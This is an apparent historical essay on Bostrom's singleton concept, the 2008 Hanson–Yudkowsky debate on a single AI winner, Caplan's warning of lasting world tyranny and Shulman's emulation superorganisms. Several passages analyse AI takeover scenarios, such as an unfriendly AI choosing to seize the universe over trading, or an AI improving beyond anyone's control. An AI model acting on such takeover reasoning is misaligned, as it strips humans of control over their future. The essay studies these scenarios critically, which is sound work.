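Someone could object that art and play survive competition in nature. A peacock's tail is a burden, but it advertises its owner's health, and human displays of wit or skill may work the same way. Bostrom replied that many such displays serve to attract mates, whereas uploads reproduce by copying. Uploads could also prove their qualities more easily by letting an auditor inspect them, much as a bank today prefers a borrower's financial records to an expensive watch. He added that some extravagant displays have little value in themselves, such as the potlatch ceremonies of the Kwakiutl, in which rival chiefs publicly destroyed great wealth. These replies do not show that play would disappear, and Bostrom claimed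 only that nobody could be confident it would survive.

### Two ways of being outcompeted

Bostrom called agents who remain conscious and keep their interests "eudaemonic", from the Greek word for flourishing. He distinguished two ways they could lose to pure competitors. They might lose their possessions and die out, or keep them while their share of the world's wealth shrank.

Suppose agents who keep their leisure hold 99% of all wealth and increase it by 2% a year, while pure competitors hold 1% and increase it by 3%. After t years, the ratio of the first group's wealth to the second's is 99 × (1.02/1.03)ᵗ. The two groups have equal wealth after about 470 years, and after 1,000 years the first group holds about 0.6% of the total.

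By then the first group is also about 400 million times richer than it was at the start, since 1.02¹⁰⁰⁰ is roughly 4 × 10⁸. If nobody robs its members, they have lost only in relative terms. Bostrom still called this outcome a disaster, because pure competitors would use up space, sunlight and matter that could have supported more meaningful lives. That judgement depends on what one values, and someone who cares mainly that the leisured agents are safe and content has much less to regret.

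But wealth cannot multiply by 400 million in every millennium. Bostrom noted that even colonists travelling at the speed of light would gain resources only as a power of the elapsed time, whereas an unchecked population grows exponentially. Once total wealth stops growing, one group can gain only at the other's expense. If the first group's share then falls from 99% to 0.6%, it has lost more than 99% of what it owned. Bostrom also doubted that such a group could protect its property for long against much richer neighbours.

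The result depends on the gap of one percentage point lasting for centuries. Leisured agents might close the gap by working and saving as hard as their rivals and putting off enjoyment until growth ended, when they would still hold 99%. Bostrom thought some might survive this way, but he feared they would have to suppress their inclinations forever or would lose them. The strategy's success therefore depends on whether the competition ever ends and whether the agents still want to enjoy themselves when it does.

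### Why he thought only global control would help

Bostrom considered two remedies. The first was to prevent pure competitors from arising. Uploads could avoid random mutations by checking each copy against the original, but people also change through learning, enhancement and new combinations of modules, and nobody could foresee all the results. Preventing such changes would require a society so static that it would be undesirable in itself. Some people alive today would also happily give up leisure and make many copies of themselves. In the example, pure competitors who started with only a millionth of the world's wealth would still catch up after about 1,400 years.

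The second was to change the "fitness function", the conditions that determine which kinds of agent multiply. A government could ban outsourcing, but Bostrom preferred to tax it and subsidise eudaemonic minds, so that people would still outsource the tasks where it helped most. In the example, a yearly tax of just under 1% on the competitors' wealth would cut their growth to 2% and hold both groups' shares steady. Bostrom thought agents without feelings would need restraining only if they reduced the room available to eudaemonic agents. Others, such as robots that owned property, might make everyone else richer.

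Bostrom saw three problems with the free-market objection that no tax is necessary because people who value leisure can pay for it themselves. Powerful competitors might seize other people's property, openly or by influencing the law. Eudaemonic agents might also change their values over time or have offspring with different ones. Bostrom suggested exploring whether an upload could guard against this by giving a trusted copy of itself the authority to undo changes it would not have approved. Finally, a million people might want joyful beings to exist in the distant future, yet each might contribute nothing because one contribution would make no noticeable difference.

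The last step, which Bostrom had sketched in 2002, is that no single country could keep up such a tax. Competitors within the country would slow to 2%, but those abroad would continue at 3%. The country would then steadily lose its share of the world's wealth, just as its leisured citizens would have lost their share of the country's wealth without the tax. A government that foresaw this might drop the tax well before it felt the effects, so only an authority with no outside rivals could maintain it. The two arming states faced the same problem, but with weapons instead of economic growth.

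Bostrom also asked whether a war over resources might produce a safe outcome without anyone planning it. Advanced minds might be able to commit themselves permanently and verifiably to an alliance, perhaps by letting others scan them. Rival coalitions would then bargain for members, and some eudaemonic agents would probably join the winning side. Those agents would be permanently safe because no member could break the commitment. But the winning coalition would be a singleton, and Bostrom thought it better to create one directly, without the waste and risk of the war.

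A singleton that spread through space would face the enforcement problem that Hanson had described. Bostrom suggested that it give every colonist a fundamental desire to obey its basic laws, including a law that all descendants must share this desire. It could delay large-scale colonisation until it knew how to do this reliably. The singleton would then not need to chase lawbreakers across the galaxy, but only if the builders could keep the colonists' goals fixed over many generations. Bostrom granted that the proposal might seem "technologically daunting".

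### Other ways to escape competition

*Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, by Guive Assadi of the Center for the Governance of AI, later reconsidered the claim that only a singleton could prevent an "evolutionary future". Assadi used this term for a future in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. One of the paper's historical examples is farming. Early farmers were hungrier and sicker than hunter-gatherers, but farmland fed more people, so farmers tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years nearly everyone became a farmer, though nobody had decided that humanity should take up farming.

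Assadi listed three conditions that could prevent such a future. A world government could ban practices that give an advantage but that nobody wants. Independent powers could coordinate closely enough to do the same. Or defence could become so much stronger than attack that each community could ignore its competitors.

Coordination among independent powers is closer to Bostrom's position than it appears, because he counted a stable alliance of leading powers as a form of singleton. With a definition that broad, the claim that only a singleton can control evolution is almost true by definition. But the form still matters in practice, because states that agree to tax one kind of machine and otherwise govern themselves keep armies and courts with which they can resist an abuse, unlike states that have handed all final authority to one agency.

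Strong defence is a real but partial alternative to a singleton. It would protect what a leisured community already has, but it would not stop faster rivals from claiming the rest of the galaxy, the loss that troubled Bostrom most.

Assadi proposed estimating likelihood by multiplying the chances that each condition will fail, given that the earlier ones have failed. If each chance were 50%, the probability that all three fail would be 12.5%. If an evolutionary future is inevitable when all three fail, its probability is at least 12.5%. Assadi used 50% only as an illustration and recommended no particular estimate. The purpose was to show that dismissing the danger requires being very confident about at least one of the conditions.

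Assadi also explained why the danger is easy to underestimate. Incomes today are far above subsistence, and technology changes too quickly for competition to eliminate every inefficient custom, but both conditions may end. Assadi left open how bad an evolutionary future would be, and warned that attempts to prevent one might fail or create other serious risks. In the 2020s, other writers revived a similar fear called "gradual disempowerment", meaning a slow loss of human influence as machines take over more of society's work.

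### The advantages and dangers in the 2005 note

In the 2005 note, Bostrom treated harmful evolution as one of four problems that a good singleton might solve. Another was arms races over future weapons that could cause extinction. He pointed out that an arms race is costly even if no war follows. A singleton could also prevent Hanson's colonisation race.

The remaining problem was that one state, group or person might gain a decisive technological advantage and use it to harm everyone else or take an enormous share of the world's resources. Bostrom recognised that the winner might become a singleton. He argued that a singleton established beforehand could have shared the benefits more fairly. This is an argument for acting before anyone has a lead, when no party knows it will win and all have some reason to accept fair terms.

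The greatest danger was that the singleton would be a bad one. States can turn bad too, but if a singleton does, the whole civilisation goes with it. Bostrom wrote that "all the eggs are in one basket". He then listed what usually limits the damage when a single state fails:

- more successful states overtake it
- other states invade or intervene
- some of its people emigrate
- science and technology reach it from abroad
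- the example of flourishing societies elsewhere inspires reform or revolution

A bad singleton would have no neighbours to offer examples to copy or places to move to. Bostrom suggested that a good singleton might reduce this hazard by deliberately keeping a variety of societies within it, which could supply both. But the central authority would decide how much variety to allow, and a singleton that turned bad could take it away.

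Bureaucracy was a lesser drawback. Some singletons would add layers of administration, and Bostrom thought the gains from coordination might or might not outweigh this, depending on the singleton's structure and technology and on how severe the coordination problems were. His last concern was the transition. If one nation or group tried to create a singleton by force while others still had significant power, the attempt could do great harm, though attempts to prevent a singleton could sometimes be harmful too.

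Bostrom had already argued in 2002 that force might sometimes be justified for a narrower purpose. He imagined that a laboratory had built a general-purpose nanotechnology machine, that others would soon follow, and that destructive devices would be easier to make than defences against them. He thought most states would accept strict controls, and that a coalition should first put pressure on those that refused. If that failed, it should use force, even against a state that had attacked nobody. The coalition would need the power to overrule every government on this one subject. It would not need to run taxation or anything else within those states, but a state threatened with force might not believe that the coalition would limit itself to nanotechnology.

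The note gives no probabilities for the items on either list. In 2002 Bostrom had called the probability of scenarios in which a repressive world regime or a flawed superintelligence takes over "substantial", and that of losing our values through evolution "significant". He did not say which was greater. A reader who accepts all his arguments can therefore favor or oppose a singleton, depending on whether permanent tyranny or uncontrolled competition seems more likely.

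### Why he expected a singleton anyway

Bostrom gave several reasons for thinking the singleton hypothesis more likely true than not. One was the long historical trend from bands of hunter-gatherers to chiefdoms, city-states and nation states, and more recently to regional alliances and international institutions. If this continues, everyone will end up in a single organisation. But Bostrom had begun the 2004 paper by warning readers not to trust a favourable trend merely because it had lasted a long time, and the same warning applies here. The trend has also had reversals, such as the breakup of the European empires into many independent states. And earlier societies often united against a common enemy, but a union of the whole world would have no enemy outside it.

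Bostrom also thought technology could either help or hinder the formation of a singleton. Better surveillance, reliable lie detection, mind control, faster communication and AI might help one to form. Cryptography might hinder one that relied on central control, especially as people moved more of their lives and business online. A breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology could also give a single agency a decisive lead, which it might use to stop others from catching up.

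Bostrom also thought people might come to want a singleton as the problems it could solve became more obvious. A catastrophe could speed this up. He observed that the League of Nations and the United Nations, the most ambitious attempts at limited world government so far, both followed world wars. He allowed that if the costs and risks of a singleton outweighed its benefits, "enlightened resistance" might make one less likely.

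Bostrom warned that a singleton "might be perpetually stable". This makes his prediction more worrying, because some of the technologies that could keep a singleton in power, such as surveillance and mind control, are also ones he expected to help it form. A society that developed them to enforce an arms treaty would also give a future ruler the means to stay in power.

Permanence also gives a reason to wait before forming a singleton, unless the technologies in question could destroy the world during the delay. A world of many powers that drifts toward a bad future may still get a chance to form a singleton later, at least until pure competitors have taken over, but people who form a bad and stable singleton don't get a second chance.

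### What a technological lead can and cannot produce

Any arrangement that can solve global coordination problems could bring the benefits Bostrom described. A federation, a dictator, a machine or a shared moral code could end an arms race. But a technological lead could not produce all of these. A lead gives power to whoever has it, most likely a government, a company, a small group, an enhanced upload or a machine. It cannot make distant cultures converge on the same values or spread a moral code that people have reasons to follow. It would produce a democratic world republic only if the winner chose to give its power away.

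The argument about evolution depends especially on who wins the technological race. A singleton protects leisure and consciousness only if it wants to tax the agents that would crowd them out, and winning the race is no evidence that the winner will want to. By Bostrom's own reasoning, parties that put everything into staying competitive should tend to get ahead, so the race might select the kind of agent the singleton was meant to restrain and give it permanent power.

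Among the advantages of a singleton, Bostrom lists the prevention of disasters, including a private seizure of power that an early and fairer singleton could stop. In discussing the hypothesis, he also describes a decisive lead held by one agency as a plausible way for a singleton to form. The two passages are consistent because the first is about what would be good and the second is about what might happen. But evidence that a lead will produce a singleton is not evidence that this singleton will bring the benefits he lists. A reader who confuses the two claims could take the case for global coordination as a case for winning the race.

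Bostrom did not make that inference. He ended the 2004 paper by saying that even if only a singleton could prevent the ultimate catastrophe, which policies to promote now would be "a separate question", because creating one might increase the risk of a permanent and oppressive global regime. He also did not say in the note how large a lead would have to be, or whether any one project was likely to get it.

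## 2008: Hanson and Yudkowsky on a single winner

Bostrom had not said how large a lead a project would need to become a singleton, or how likely any project was to get one. Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about both questions on *Overcoming Bias* in November and December 2008. Hanson expected AI to spread through the economy much as earlier inventions had, while Yudkowsky expected one machine to leave everyone else far behind. On 29 and 30 November they also argued about whether it was dangerous to describe AI as a race with a single winner. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) reprinted the posts with many of the comments.

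### The posts that started the quarrel

Hanson opened with an imaginary company called UberTool, which uses its tools to build better tools and keeps the improvements secret until it can dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that the plan could work. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, an engineer who proposed in 1962 to build computer tools that would help people improve those same tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed a thousand professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson thought this happened because good tools need thousands of small insights from a large community as well as a few big ones, so a small team cannot get far on its own.

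He then described an economy in which firms sell emulations of skilled workers for profit. Shulman replied in the comments that no American or Chinese president who understood the stakes would leave such a firm in private hands. He imagined a state that copies only capable and loyal people, tests the copies exhaustively, and puts some of them in charge of its military robots. The rest improve their own software until the state can take control of the whole planet, which produces "a global singleton with the values of the national project".

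Hanson thought firms would choose people for their sanity and earning power, and that even copies of one person would quarrel, as twins do. He compared the scenario to a project run by Stalin. Shulman answered that social democrats or libertarians might do the same if they thought the likely alternative was the wasteful race to colonise space that Hanson himself had described. Hanson told Shulman his comments sounded like "crazy paranoid rants".

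On 23 November Shulman used Hanson's own scenario to argue against him. In that scenario, most emulations earn just enough to rent the hardware they run on. Suppose a server farm houses millions of copies of a programmer called Alice, all expert in one programming language. When a new language replaces it, copies of another programmer, Bob, can do the work more cheaply, so the owner prepares to evict the Alices, which would kill them. If they resist, capital owners will probably lose their capital. If the owner can make them submit, Shulman argued, somebody could also use obedient emulations to create a global singleton.

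Given this argument, Hanson could not assume obedient workers and ignore what else they might do. But several owners could each have an obedient workforce and deter one another. Hanson later suggested that emulations might instead respect human property because they rely on the same institutions to keep peace among themselves. That would require neither total control nor a revolt, though respecting human property is a lot to expect of someone who, like Alice, is about to die.

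The economist James Miller described something closer to an ordinary arms race. He expected governments to spend trillions on emulation once they saw it was possible. The American and Chinese militaries might both prefer to go slowly and make the technology safe, but each would do better by taking huge risks to develop it first, whatever the other did.

### A one-day lead

In *Total Nano Domination*, on 27 November, Yudkowsky asked why nobody had used an early lead in computing to take over the world. He answered that a computer company buys its chips and electricity from others, so it can speed up only its own small part of the process. A group with advanced nanotechnology might make its own parts and power, and could then use each improvement to make the next without waiting for suppliers.

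Even so, he thought nanotechnology might arrive without a single winner, because machines that can copy themselves would develop gradually. A country might first have machines that make 50% of their own parts, then 90%, then 99%, while its rivals followed close behind and kept their nuclear missiles. The leading country would also have to design weapons or some other means of governing, and a week's lead might not be enough time.

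He thought emulations running on nanocomputers would make a race much less stable. Suppose one state's emulations become able to do research a day before anyone else's and run at 10,000 times human speed. An hour gives them more than a year of working time, and the day gives them about 27 years. If they spend the first hour raising their speed to 100,000 times human speed, the next hour gives them more than eleven years. The state could publish its methods so that others could keep up, but it would have to trust that none of its partners was hiding a way to run emulations even faster.

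This result depends on very fast computers being ready before the emulations are. If the first emulations ran at a hundredth of human speed, a day's lead would give them only about 14 minutes of thought. Yudkowsky acknowledged this. He also did not expect the scenario to happen, because he thought someone would first use such computers to build an unfriendly AI. He used the scenario to illustrate a general claim that races become less stable as one group controls more of the process that improves its technology.

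### "Total Tech Wars"

Hanson quoted Yudkowsky and Shulman at the start of *Total Tech Wars*, his post of 29 November. He wrote that every new technology helps some people more than others, so anyone can describe it as a conflict. Anyone can also describe a conflict as a total war, by assuming that the other side will accept nothing less than complete victory and that every gain for one side is a loss for the other. People who believe this stop sharing technology, suppress disagreement among themselves and put everything into winning. They may not fire a shot for years, because the best strategy may be to grow quietly and build weapons at the end.

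Hanson called total war "a self-fulfilling prophecy" that exists whenever any substantial group believes in it. Someone with good reason to think that powerful rivals see a technology as a total war might have to treat it as one too. He therefore asked people not to discuss emulation in terms that others could reasonably take as a sign of intent to fight, and not to read too much into other people's discussions of possible total war.

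In the earlier example of two states, beliefs made no difference, because arming was better whatever the other state did. Hanson's argument fits a slightly different game. Suppose arming alone brings a state 2 instead of 4, because it ruins profitable trade. The other payoffs stay the same, at 3 each if both show restraint, 1 each if both arm, and 0 for a state that shows restraint while its neighbour arms. Each state now wants to do whatever its neighbour does.

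Let p be one state's estimate of the chance that its neighbour will arm. Restraint is worth 3(1 − p) on average, and arming is worth 2(1 − p) + p, or 2 − p. Arming is the better choice when p is above one half. If both states put the chance at 40%, they stay at peace. If talk of an inevitable race raises both estimates to 60%, they arm, although the weapons have not changed.

Hanson also argued from history that governments had wasted a lot of money on races that some region supposedly had to win, and that they tended to overestimate the advantage of being first. He said that most competition takes place among people who respect each other's property, and that the winners rarely hurt others much by spending their gains. He accepted that a sudden breakthrough could make one group enormously rich if emulations were already far cheaper than human workers. But he saw no reason why that group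 had to turn its wealth into weapons, and he asked what made this technology different from other big ones.

Hanson's advice is a problem when the danger is real, because governments are unlikely to negotiate a treaty about a danger that people avoid describing. Shulman had already told Hanson that he did not think war was inevitable. He thought an unstable arms race over a winner-take-all technology could end with treaties backed by inspection, or with everyone trusting the leading developer's motives, and he preferred treaties. Hanson did say that people should stay open to evidence that powerful groups were preparing to fight, but he did not explain how to discuss that evidence without making a fight more likely.

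### Three technology landscapes

Yudkowsky replied in the comments that he called such situations "winner take all" and would never have used a phrase as combative as "total tech war". A technology could have one winner without any fighting. He also pointed out that he had designed coherent extrapolated volition partly so that well-meaning projects would have less to fight over. He then described three kinds of technology landscape.

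| Landscape | If developers keep their advances to themselves | If developers share their advances |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth | No single winner | No single winner |
| Steep | One developer pulls ahead and dominates | No single winner |
| Cliffs, or advances that are hard to share | One developer can take over | One developer can still take over |

In a steep landscape, a developer working alone builds each advance on its previous ones, so its lead compounds. Sharing prevents this because each developer then controls only a small part of the total progress. Where there are cliffs, sharing works only until someone makes the discovery that takes them over one. A developer might also leave the sharing agreement and keep its own research secret while still reading what everyone else publishes.

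Yudkowsky concluded that a prophecy of total war can be self-fulfilling only in a steep landscape, because that is the only kind in which the outcome depends on whether people share. He thought the landscape for nanotechnology was probably steep, but that the one for AI had cliffs. In the example, a cliff might raise the payoff for arming alone from 2 to 1,000. Arming would then be better whatever the states believed about each other, and polite language would not help.

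Yudkowsky used similar numbers for an unfriendly AI that has nanotechnology when nobody else does. If it shares the technology and trades, it gets 10 units of whatever it values. If it takes over the universe, it gets 1,000. He expected it to take over, and asked Hanson whether this was false or merely "true but forbidden to speak".

The gap is so large that even if a failed attempt left the AI with nothing, trying would be worth more than trading as long as its chance of success was above 1%. But Yudkowsky had assumed the main point in dispute by supposing that one AI had nanotechnology and its rivals did not. Hanson replied that he was not forbidding anyone to speak. He said that an AI that saw itself in a total war would of course fight, but that Yudkowsky still needed a very good argument that AI differed so much from every earlier technology.

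A world with many AIs might not be safe for people either. In December Hanson argued that such AIs would leave people alone, because exterminating humans would threaten the legal institutions the AIs needed to deal with one another. Yudkowsky answered that if the AIs did not care about people, they could easily agree to exclude "statue-slow" humans from those institutions. Hanson thought such an agreement would be hard to reach without damaging the institutions. History gives each of them some support, since legal systems have protected weak minorities and have also stripped them of their rights while continuing to work well for everyone else.

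### "Singletons Rule OK"

Yudkowsky gave his full answer on 30 November in *Singletons Rule OK*. He defined a winner-take-all technology as one that tends to give a local party the option of becoming a singleton, a term Bostrom had introduced. He was describing the technology, without making a moral claim. A party with the option might not use it, or might become a singleton and never tell anyone how to live. Developers might also prevent the situation by signing binding agreements in advance and enforcing them with continuous monitoring or inspection of each other's source code.

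Yudkowsky said he found Hanson's attitude hard to understand, because a future without a singleton seemed "obviously abhorrent" to him. He argued that if many independent parties can attack one another, they will spend huge resources on defence and deterrence. Without a central system of property rights, he expected colonists to race to burn the cosmic commons, as Hanson's own model predicted. He also feared private cruelty on an enormous scale, and imagined a serial killer's descendant who owned a computer powered by a star, held a septillion captive minds in it and defended it against anyone who tried to rescue them.

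His conclusion was more cautious than the title. He thought a satisfactory future needed, "if not a singleton", some stable global properties that would prevent these outcomes. That leaves room for a treaty or a widely shared law, and it brings him closer to Hanson than the word "abhorrent" suggests. The captive minds are a reason to enforce at least one law everywhere, but they do not show that one agency should control everything else.

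Yudkowsky also said that if he was wrong about cliffs, and minds could not improve themselves fast enough for one to take over, he would try to have emulations set up a "centralized Constitutional operating system". Majority vote would control its root account, which can change anything on a computer. The system's main purpose would be to keep the emulations' descendants from having to burn the cosmic commons.

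This plan resembles the Sysop with voters in charge. Unlike human voters, emulations can copy themselves, so a losing faction could make more voters. The constitution would have to limit copying or count votes in some other way, and whoever chose the rule would settle much of the future. Shulman had noticed a few days earlier that a democracy that released large numbers of emulations would have to deny them the vote or hand them political power.

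### What the readers said

A reader named Chris answered that government was one of his deepest fears, and that any singleton would be an absolute power, however people controlled it. He thought that if a group held that power, the struggle to control the group would become more important than anything else. Democratic control did not reassure him, because someone would have to write the constitution, and he saw no reason to expect that person to turn down a crown as George Washington had. He preferred rival powers with "lots of incidental casualties" to any singleton he could imagine, because freedom might return from time to time under rival powers, while he expected a tyrant to eventually seize control of a singleton and keep it.

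Yudkowsky replied that Acton's dictum about power applies to humans and not to a properly designed Friendly AI. He conceded that it was not simple to work out how to build the machine or to trust the people who set it up, who had been Chris's worry all along. The reply also does little to defend the fallback plan, in which human minds running on computers would hold the root account and presumably keep whatever tendency to corruption they had before.

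Another reader, Russell, suggested that a hundred neighbours could stop the serial killer without a singleton by aiming star-powered lasers at his solar system and giving him an ultimatum. Yudkowsky asked how they would know what was happening inside, since a computer running suffering minds would look like any other from a distance. Russell answered that a healthy society could require verifiable accounts of how people used their resources, and that the killer would need suppliers and subcontractors, who might give him away.

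Shulman pointed out that Bostrom counted even a widely shared moral code as a singleton. Russell replied that if the word was that broad, then "we are already in a singleton", and that nobody would object to keeping that part of the present world. The present world is a singleton only in this broad sense, since no agency today has the two powers in Bostrom's definition.

Shulman and Russell also disagreed about whether neighbours would intervene. Shulman thought competition would favour colonists who did not use resources to rescue strangers. Russell replied that rescuers could take the killer's property as compensation. He added that there might be too few generations for evolution to produce such ruthless colonists. If each settled star sends out one new colony per generation, the number of colonies doubles every generation and reaches 10²² stars in only about 73 generations. That may or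 may not be enough for the selection that Hanson's model requires.

Shulman also argued for a singleton on the grounds that people might be wrong about morality. He wrote that a singleton could dissolve itself if it changed its mind, whereas nobody could call back a wave of colonists. This works for a singleton that stays willing to reconsider, but a bad one would probably refuse to dissolve.

### What Hanson conceded

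Hanson said he might well join Yudkowsky's coalition if its assumptions were true. In a post on 30 November, he summarised those assumptions as he understood them. An AI might go from far below human intelligence to far above it in less than a week. It would then be almost impossible to control, and its earlier behaviour would reveal little about its goals. If nobody could stop all other attempts to build such an AI, the only reasonable strategy would be to try to build a friendly one first.

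Hanson accepted that last step but doubted the earlier ones. He most doubted that an AI would improve faster than other teams could react. He also wondered whether its makers could slow it down near human level to examine its goals, and whether fast emulations could keep track of it. It was not obvious to him that people should refuse a singleton if they could choose which kind they got. He mainly feared the war that might be needed to create one.

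Yudkowsky wanted Hanson to look for ways to avoid such a war, and suggested that even slowing AI down by regulation would be better than promising to fight. Hanson said that announcing a plan to build an AI that would take over the world sounded like a declaration of total war. Yudkowsky protested that he had not stabbed anyone, and that he cooperated with the world every time he went to a supermarket.

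Hanson replied that a project that says its AI will take over the world could start a serious conflict even if no AI could actually do it. He compared this to a human about to step on an ant. To the ant, this is total war, even if the human is hardly trying, but a human who announced the intention and badly underestimated the ant could get hurt. Yudkowsky had defended his own intentions and methods, but rivals would react to what they thought his machine might do. On 7 December Hanson wrote that most people who thought such a plan could succeed would see it as an act of war, however benevolent its author claimed the machine would be.

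In the same post, Hanson said that Yudkowsky should go ahead anyway if he was sure of his premises. But he thought that if most people agreed with Yudkowsky, governments would regulate AI as severely as nuclear weapons. This weakens the case for trying to finish first, which assumes that nobody can stop the other projects. The more people accept that AI is so dangerous, the better the chance of stopping all the projects.

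### Facts, values and later evidence

Some of the disagreement was about what people should want. On 9 December Hanson described history as a slow accumulation of useful designs and habits, in which values had always changed and would keep changing. He called Yudkowsky's alternative "a God to rule us all". Yudkowsky asked him to name a change in values he would consider a disaster. Hanson offered an example he did not find terrible, a future in which emulations are only mildly upset at dying because other recent copies of them survive.

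Yudkowsky thought a future in which nobody shared his values would be nearly worthless to him. He wrote that if Hanson could not name anything good that would survive without anyone valuing it, people should accept almost any risk to prevent that future. Hanson said he was describing the universe as it is, not as he wanted it to be. Two people could agree on every forecast about AI and still disagree about this, so AI experiments could not settle it.

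Hanson and Yudkowsky returned several times to the factual questions of how fast AI would progress and how widely that progress would spread. LessWrong Wiki's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* lists a live debate in 2011, a post by Hanson in 2014 and an exchange in 2017 about AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go without studying human games.

Later evidence on whether AI systems can share what they learn mostly favours Hanson. Yudkowsky had argued in 2008 that AI designs differed too much for one system to use what another had learned. Hanson predicted that designs would converge, as they usually do once a technology becomes commercial, and that groups with common standards would beat loners who started from scratch. The leading language models of 2025 and 2026 are mostly variants of one design, the transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017. Developers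 can also train one model on another's output. Several companies in the United States and China have models that are among the best or close to them, and none has yet turned a lead into control over the others. So far, progress looks gradual or rapid rather than marked by sudden jumps.

The evidence about where an AI's abilities come from is more mixed. Hanson admired Cyc, a project whose staff entered common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand, and he dismissed the idea of simply feeding raw data into the right architecture. Language models learned far more from ordinary text than Cyc's staff typed in, which counts against him. But people wrote that text, and Hanson had also said an AI would need to inherit "big chunks of the vast human content heritage". Yudkowsky had worried about "a brain in a box in a basement", whereas the leading models need data centres that are hard to hide.

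The evidence on speed is weaker. Hanson estimated that Yudkowsky's scenario required an AI's abilities to double about sixty times in roughly a week, or once every three hours, and nothing like that has happened. Yudkowsky objected that he expected some years of work before an AI reached the critical point, after which it would improve between a hundredfold and a millionfold before it had nanotechnology. Because he placed the sudden jump after an AI could strongly improve itself, years of shared progress before that point fit both his forecast and Hanson's.

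## 2008–2013: Tyranny, obedient workers and the danger of races

Hanson and Yudkowsky had argued mainly about whether one project could get far ahead of all the others. Over the next five years, other writers looked more closely at the dangers of either outcome. A single authority might become a tyranny that nobody could end, but without one, rivals in a hurry might build an AI that caused a disaster. Shulman helped to develop both arguments.

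### World government as a route to lasting tyranny

One of the main attacks on central control was a chapter that Bostrom himself had requested. In a post for Econlib (2005), an economics website, the economist Bryan Caplan wrote that Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Cirkovic had asked him for a chapter on whether a stable totalitarian world order might emerge. "The Totalitarian Threat" appeared in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008).

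Caplan thought the totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century ended because they failed at succession, not because of bad policies. Communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people, and reform came when conditions were comparatively good. Eventually, after the old leaders died, someone took over who was unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth. Caplan thought this happened mostly because freer and richer countries existed alongside the totalitarian ones. Senior officials were the most likely to see those countries for themselves, and they lost faith in their own system.

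A totalitarian state can close its borders to prevent this, but then it cannot borrow ideas, and its neighbours eventually overtake it. A totalitarian world government would have nobody to fall behind, and its officials would have no direct evidence that a better life was possible. Stagnation might even help it, because a rule against all change is easier to apply than a rule against only the changes that threaten the regime. Bostrom had already written that a bad singleton would have no neighbours to overtake it or inspire reform. Caplan added that foreign countries also influence a regime's future leaders, who on his account were the ones who ended totalitarian rule.

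Bostrom suggested in correspondence that a democratic world government might protect people from a totalitarian one better than the present system does. Caplan replied in a footnote that any world government would begin democratically but would have at least a modest chance of turning totalitarian, with no free country left outside it. He also doubted Bostrom's idea that a breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology could let one country subdue the rest, because modern communications would spread the breakthrough too quickly. If he was wrong about that, his warning becomes more serious, since a world state founded by conquest would not even begin as a democracy.

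Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. His estimate drops to 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not fall in that time, and rises to 25% if it falls to one. He offered these figures as guesses that would make disagreements clearer. They imply at most a 20% chance that a single world state forms, since 25% of 20% is already 5%.

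These guesses imply that going from many countries to one adds about 25 percentage points to the risk of lasting tyranny. If such a tyranny is as bad as extinction, a world state is worth having only if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than that, for example from 40% to below 15%. Caplan suspected that endless totalitarianism might be worse than extinction, in which case the reduction would have to be even larger. He accepted that a small chance of tyranny is the lesser evil if humanity is otherwise doomed. But he thought history showed that people underrate doing nothing, and he feared that exaggerated worries about doomsday would become the excuse for a world government.

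The evidence for the 25% figure is thin. Caplan's account of why totalitarian rule ends rests largely on a few changes of leader in the Soviet Union and China, and no state has ever governed the world. He wrote on Econlib (2008) that he had never lost a night's sleep over the danger, and that of all the threats in the book only nuclear war worried him.

James Hughes thought the people who studied catastrophic risks were too afraid of government. In *Strengthening Transnational Governance to Mitigate Risks* (2008), he complained of their "strong libertarian bias". He had argued for world government in a college application essay in 1978 and had not changed his mind. When a speaker called the risks of government severe, Hughes replied that anarchy has risks too. Caplan's figures leave out the risks of anarchy because he estimated only the chance of tyranny.

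### Copies of one loyal mind

Tyrants have always needed soldiers, clerks and police, any of whom might disobey. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) considered what would change if a government could copy its staff. He used the word "superorganism" for a group of related emulations that are ready to sacrifice themselves for their shared aims.

The government would first save a copy of one mind. Every copy made from that file would begin with the same motives and loyalties, so the government could put as many as it liked through psychological tests and staged situations, and could inspect the software directly. The copies would normally diverge as they had different experiences, so members of a superorganism would agree to work only briefly before the government deleted them and started fresh copies from the same file. Their short lives would also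 limit the problem Hanson had raised in 2008, that copies of one person would quarrel as twins do.

Some people might agree to this. Shulman cited a survey of philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives. Someone with a similar view might regard being deleted and replaced with last night's copy as no worse than forgetting an evening out. Others might accept deletion as a soldier accepts the risk of death, especially if another copy could continue their life's projects.

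Competition would also favour workers who agreed to be deleted. An employer could save a worker at a moment of peak concentration, start a copy from that moment for each short job and delete it afterwards. Shulman thought this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take under an hour. Workers who refused to be deleted would then struggle to pay for the computers they ran on.

War might favour superorganisms as well. Shulman imagined two powers at odds. Either could destroy the other by striking first, but it would lose 90% of its own population to retaliation. Self-interested people would each face a 90% chance of death, which should deter them. A superorganism could treat the loss as routine and replace its members as it built new hardware. Shulman concluded that superorganisms would tend to predominate unless a singleton controlled the competition.

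A ruler with such a file could staff an army, a bureaucracy and a police force with billions of copies, perhaps one for every other resident. Shulman thought the copies might enforce a ban on weapons of mass destruction or a liberal constitution, but might also enforce permanent totalitarianism. He cited Caplan's chapter in the Bostrom and Cirkovic volume, where Caplan wrote that the most dangerous technologies would be those that solved the problem of succession. A saved mind does not age, and each new copy starts without anything earlier copies learned abroad.

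Copying also removes a safeguard that comes from people being different. Suppose a ruler orders ten officers to carry out a massacre, and each has a 10% chance of refusing. If they are different people who decide independently, the chance that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If they are copies of one officer in the same state, they will probably all make the same choice, so the chance of any refusal is only 10%. The ruler can also test the officer in advance by simulating the order, and copy a different officer if the first one refuses. But this is risky for the ruler too, because any hidden disloyalty that the tests miss will be present in every copy.

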